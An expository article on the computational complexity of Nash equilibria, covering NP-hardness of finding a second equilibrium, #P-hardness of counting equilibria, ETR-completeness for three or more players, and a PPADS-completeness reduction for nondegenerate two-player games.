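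The class *NP* contains yes-or-no questions rather than searches. Whenever the answer is yes, a short proof exists that a computer can check quickly. The standard example is *satisfiability*, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be quickly converted into it. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would solve every problem in NP quickly. P, the class of yes-or-no questions that have fast algorithms, would then equal NP, but most researchers believe that the two are different.

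Deciding whether the graph has a second path is NP-complete, even if we know the start and finish of one path. To see why, take a formula and, alongside the known path, reserve two points for each way of choosing true or false for its variables. Draw an arrow from the first point to the second if the choice makes the formula true, and leave both points isolated if it doesn't. A short program can work out these arrows by evaluating the formula. The graph then has a second path exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and knowing the first path doesn't help us decide whether it is.

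### Finding the first equilibrium

According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), Papadimitriou defined PPAD largely to describe the difficulty of finding an equilibrium, and conjectured that the problem was complete for the class. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved this for close approximations in games with several players (*The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, 2009), and Chen, Deng and Teng proved it for two players (*Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, 2007). The proofs turn the two programs into a game where, in every equilibrium, the players' probabilities carry out the programs' calculations one logical step at a time.

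The problem can be hard even when the payoffs are simple. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026) considers two-player games in which every payoff is 0 or 1 and each row and column of either player's table contains at most three 1s. Even finding an approximate equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PPAD. When each row and column contains at most two 1s, there is a polynomial-time algorithm.

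Someone who already has an equilibrium has solved this problem. Looking for a second one is different because it may not exist.

### A second equilibrium that depends on a formula

*Nash and Correlated Equilibria* (Gilboa and Zemel, 1989) showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has a unique equilibrium. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) used a single construction to prove many results of this kind, even for symmetric two-player games.

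Their construction starts with a formula in *n* variables that joins *clauses* by "and". Each clause joins *literals* by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. Each player has one strategy for each literal, one for each variable, one for each clause, and an extra strategy, which we call Default. The table gives the payoff to a player who uses the row strategy.

| | Against a literal | Against a variable or clause | Against Default |
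|---|---|---|---|
| **A literal** | 1, but −2 against its negation | −2 | −2 |
| **A variable** | 2, but 2 − *n* against itself or its negation as a literal | −2 | −2 |
| **A clause** | 2, but 2 − *n* against a literal it contains | −2 | −2 |
| **Default** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both players choosing Default is an equilibrium, because anything else would earn −2. We know this before we have looked at the formula.

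In any other equilibrium, each player must sometimes choose something else, because Default is the only best response to Default. When neither player chooses Default, their payoffs add up to at most 2, and reach 2 only if both choose literals that do not contradict each other. Either player could earn 1 instead by switching to Default, so if their payoffs averaged less than 2 in total, at least one player would do better by always choosing Default. The players therefore choose only literals that never contradict the other player's, and each earns exactly 1. Neither can ever choose Default, since Default would then be strictly better for the other player.

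The variable and clause strategies impose the remaining conditions. Choosing a variable earns 2 − *nq*, where *q* is the total probability that the opponent gives to its two literals. This is more than 1 if *q* is less than 1/*n*, so each of the *n* variables must receive a probability of exactly 1/*n*. Since the players never contradict each other, both must put all of this probability on the same literal, so these literals consistently make each variable true or false. Choosing a clause would earn 2 if it contained none of these literals, so every clause must contain at least one, and the formula is satisfied.

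Conversely, if a choice satisfies the formula, the game has an equilibrium in which both players mix equally over its literals. The game therefore has one equilibrium for each satisfying choice, plus the one at Default.

For example, the formula "(*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or not *b*)" is true when exactly one of the variables is true. The game has nine strategies per player and three equilibria. In the first, both players choose Default. In the second, both mix *a* and not-*b* equally, and in the third, both mix not-*a* and *b* equally. Mixing *a* and *b* is not an equilibrium, because the second clause contains neither, so a player who switched to that clause would earn 2.

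A fast algorithm for deciding whether a two-player game has another equilibrium, given one of them, would therefore solve satisfiability. We would write down the game, give the algorithm the equilibrium at Default and read off the answer. A second equilibrium proves that the answer is yes, and if there is one, there is one whose probabilities are fractions of polynomial length. The problem is therefore also in NP, which makes it NP-complete.

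The same argument applies to listing the rest. Since the list can be exponentially long, we ask only for a method whose running time is polynomial in the combined size of the game and the list. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the list contains only Default, so the method must stop within a time we can calculate in advance. We run it for that long. If it stops without finding another equilibrium, the formula is unsatisfiable. If it finds one or is still running, the formula is satisfiable. Such a method would therefore imply that P = NP, even if we gave it the first equilibrium.

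The difficulty is specific to Nash equilibria. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator picks a combination of pure strategies at random and privately tells each player their own strategy, and no player can gain by disobeying. The conditions on the mediator's probabilities are linear, and Gilboa and Zemel show that we can decide in polynomial time whether a game has only one correlated equilibrium.

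Blum and colleagues show that finding equilibria beyond a single obvious one remains NP-hard even when each player's payoff depends on only a few other players.

### Counting the equilibria

If we knew how many equilibria a game has, we would know when to stop searching. But Conitzer and Sandholm's game has exactly one more equilibrium than there are satisfying choices, so counting its equilibria is as hard as counting those choices. That problem is complete for a class called *#P*, and appears to be much harder than deciding whether a satisfying choice exists. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that counting connected sets of equilibria is also #P-hard.

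*The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* (2019) shows that counting equilibria remains hard in symmetric games with payoffs of only 0 and 1. In its construction, a formula with *s* satisfying assignments adds *s*² equilibria, so anyone who can count them can find *s* by taking the square root. Determining whether the number of equilibria is odd or even is also hard, because *s*² is odd exactly when *s* is. In a nondegenerate game, though, the number is always odd.

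### Three or more players

With three or more players, equilibrium probabilities can be irrational, and checking them exactly can require long calculations, so deciding whether a second equilibrium exists may not be in NP.

Garg, Mehta and colleagues prove in *ETR-Completeness for Decision Versions of Multi-Player (Symmetric) Nash Equilibria* that, for any fixed number of players of three or more, deciding whether a game has more than one equilibrium is complete for the *existential theory of the reals*, or ETR. The standard problem in this class is to decide whether some real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. ETR contains NP and lies within PSPACE.

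Their proof starts from a result of Schaefer and Štefankovič, who showed that it is ETR-complete to decide whether a three-player game has an equilibrium in which no strategy has probability above 1/2. Garg and colleagues first convert this into the question of whether some equilibrium gives every player a payoff of at least *h*. To illustrate the idea with two players, they add *h* to all the original payoffs and give both players extra strategies. If one player puts more than half of their original probability on a single strategy, the other does better by moving to an extra strategy. This lowers the first player's payoff, so they move away too, and both end up with a payoff of zero. An equilibrium can therefore give both players at least *h* only if no original strategy has probability above 1/2.

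The last step is to turn this into a question about a second equilibrium. One simple way is to give each player an extra strategy, Leave, which always earns a positive payoff *h*. The original strategies earn their usual payoffs if nobody leaves and 0 if anyone does. Everyone leaving is then an equilibrium.

In any other equilibrium, every player stays with positive probability, because if one player always left, the others would leave too. The players' probabilities of using their original strategies, given that they stay, form an equilibrium of the original game. That equilibrium must give each player a payoff of at least *h*, or they would rather leave. Conversely, any equilibrium of the original game that gives everyone at least *h* is still an equilibrium when players can leave. As in the two-player construction, we know the first equilibrium in advance, and knowing it doesn't help us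 determine whether there is a second.

### Matching paths to the equilibria of a nondegenerate game

Conitzer and Sandholm's game is degenerate. When both players mix the literals of a satisfying assignment, Default also earns 1, so it is an unused best response. Adding a bonus to Default, however small, removes these equilibria, because the players cannot both earn more than 1 without playing Default. Only the equilibrium at Default remains. The result therefore leaves open whether finding a second equilibrium is easier in nondegenerate games, where every equilibrium persists after a small enough change in the payoffs.

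In September 2026, Kontogiannis and colleagues published a reduction that they use to prove that finding an equilibrium of index +1 in a nondegenerate two-player game is PPADS-complete. Earlier proofs for PPAD ensured that every equilibrium leads to an endpoint of some path, but they could create extra equilibria or fail to distinguish the starts of paths from their finishes. The new reduction turns each finish into exactly one equilibrium of index +1 and each start, except the known one, into exactly one of index −1.

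The construction has four steps.

1. Place the points of the graph along the diagonal of a large square grid, and draw each arrow as a horizontal segment followed by a vertical one. Where two lines cross, reconnect them so that they turn away from each other. This may change which start leads to which finish, but it creates and removes no endpoints.
2. Give one colour to the grid points on the lines, a second to those immediately to their left and a third to the rest. Cut each grid square into two triangles. With a small adjustment near the known start, the only triangles with corners of all three colours are at the other starts and the finishes.
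3. Assign the vectors (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, −1) to the three colours and interpolate between the corners of each triangle. The vectors add up to zero, so the result is zero only at the centres of the three-coloured triangles. Moving every point by a small multiple of its vector therefore leaves only these centres fixed. Going round a triangle, the colours appear in opposite orders at a start and at a finish, which gives the fixed points opposite indices.
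4. Convert this map into a complementarity problem and then into a two-player game. Each fixed point becomes one equilibrium with the same index. Finally, change the payoffs slightly to make the game nondegenerate without altering the supports or indices of its equilibria.

A graph with four points illustrates the result. One arrow leads from point 0, the known start, to point 1, and another leads from point 2 to point 3.

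| Point | Position | Equilibrium in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Known start | None |
| 1 | Finish | Index +1 |
| 2 | Another start | Index −1 |
| 3 | Finish | Index +1 |

If we remove the second arrow, points 2 and 3 become isolated and their equilibria disappear, leaving a game with a unique equilibrium.

Kontogiannis and colleagues credit Abheek Ghosh, Paul Goldberg and Alexandros Hollender with an earlier, independent proof that endpoints and equilibria can be matched one to one, which answers a question Chen and colleagues had raised. That proof is in "The Complexity of Computing a Unique Nash Equilibrium", listed in the *Accepted Papers* (2026) of FOCS, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. A graph with only one path gives a game with only one equilibrium, and finding that equilibrium is as hard as finding the end of the path, even if we know that there are no other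 paths. Kontogiannis and colleagues' own contribution is a matching that also preserves the signs and always produces a nondegenerate game.

An isolated equilibrium is sustainable exactly when its index is +1, so finding a sustainable equilibrium of a nondegenerate game is also PPADS-complete. Deciding whether a game is degenerate is NP-complete, so Kontogiannis and colleagues also consider a version that accepts any two-player game. The task is then to find either a regular equilibrium of index +1 or any equilibrium that is not regular, and this is PPADS-complete too.

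### A known equilibrium of index +1

The matching appears to carry the NP-hardness of a second equilibrium over to nondegenerate games. This is an inference from the reduction.

We use the graph from the beginning of this section, which hides each satisfying choice of a formula in its own one-arrow path. We make the known path a single arrow too, from the known start to a point we choose. Each satisfying choice adds one start and one finish, so a formula with *s* satisfying choices produces a nondegenerate game with 1 + 2*s* equilibria, of which *s* + 1 have index +1 and *s* have index −1.

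We also need to know one equilibrium of this game, and we can calculate the one that corresponds to the end of the known path. The position of that end in the grid determines a fixed point, and we get the equilibrium from the fixed point by evaluating the map and solving linear equations. This takes polynomial time and does not require knowing whether the formula is satisfiable.

The known equilibrium has index +1, and there is another exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Deciding whether another equilibrium exists therefore remains NP-complete even when the game is nondegenerate and the known equilibrium has index +1. Counting the equilibria also remains #P-hard, since subtracting 1 from their number and halving the result gives *s*. A method that listed the rest in time polynomial in the combined size of the game and the list would again imply that P = NP.

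The sustainability theorem rules out only local tests of a +1 equilibrium. A test that examines the whole payoff table could still succeed, but by this argument it cannot be fast for every nondegenerate game unless P = NP.

### A known equilibrium of index −1

If the known equilibrium of a nondegenerate game has index −1, the answer to the yes-or-no question is always yes. We then know two starts in the graph instead of one.

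Finding an equilibrium of index +1 is still PPADS-complete if we already know one of index −1. This is again an inference from the matching. We can take any graph with one known start, make two copies of it, and use the start in the first copy as the known start for the reduction. The start in the second copy then becomes an equilibrium of index −1, which we can calculate as before. Any equilibrium of index +1 gives a finish in one of the copies, and therefore in the original graph. The search is still PPAD-hard if we accept a new equilibrium of either index.

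Kontogiannis and colleagues cite a similar 2018 result by Hollender and Goldberg for the path problem itself. Finding a finish remains PPADS-complete even when several starts are known.

The distinction also applies to longer lists of known equilibria. If the indices of the known equilibria do not add up to +1, Lemke–Howson paths cannot pair up these equilibria and the artificial one among themselves. So for any missing label, at least one path from them leads to a new equilibrium, although that path may be exponentially long.

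Once the known indices add up to +1, there may be no more equilibria to find. Someone who starts with an equilibrium of index −1 can be sure of finding two more, both of index +1, after which the known indices add up to +1. Adding a few known paths to the graph with the formula shows that deciding whether such a list is missing an equilibrium is NP-complete as well.

### Hard games and small games

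These results concern the hardest games of each size as the size grows without limit, so they have little bearing on a game with a handful of strategies. A formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses gives a Conitzer–Sandholm game with 3*n* + *m* + 1 strategies per player. The University of Liverpool's solver, with its limit of 15, could handle a formula with three variables and five clauses. Three variables can be set to true or false in only eight ways, so we could check such a formula by hand.

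For the problem to be hard, both players must also have many strategies, because lrsNash lists all the equilibria of a nondegenerate game in polynomial time if one player's number of strategies is fixed.

A small random change in the payoffs is also unlikely to make a first equilibrium easy to find in the hard games, at least in one standard sense. *Smoothed analysis* starts with the worst possible payoffs and adds a little random noise to each. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm for finding an equilibrium, including Lemke–Howson, then has expected running time polynomial in the size of the game and the inverse of the noise level, unless randomized algorithms can solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time.

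Their theorem does not cover the search for a second equilibrium. Any amount of noise can eliminate the additional equilibria in Conitzer and Sandholm's game. Those in the nondegenerate construction survive small enough changes, but the reduction may use payoffs that differ by exponentially small amounts, so the changes may have to be extremely small too. Kontogiannis and colleagues leave open whether finding a +1 equilibrium remains PPADS-hard in some natural approximate version, where the permitted error shrinks only polynomially as the game grows.
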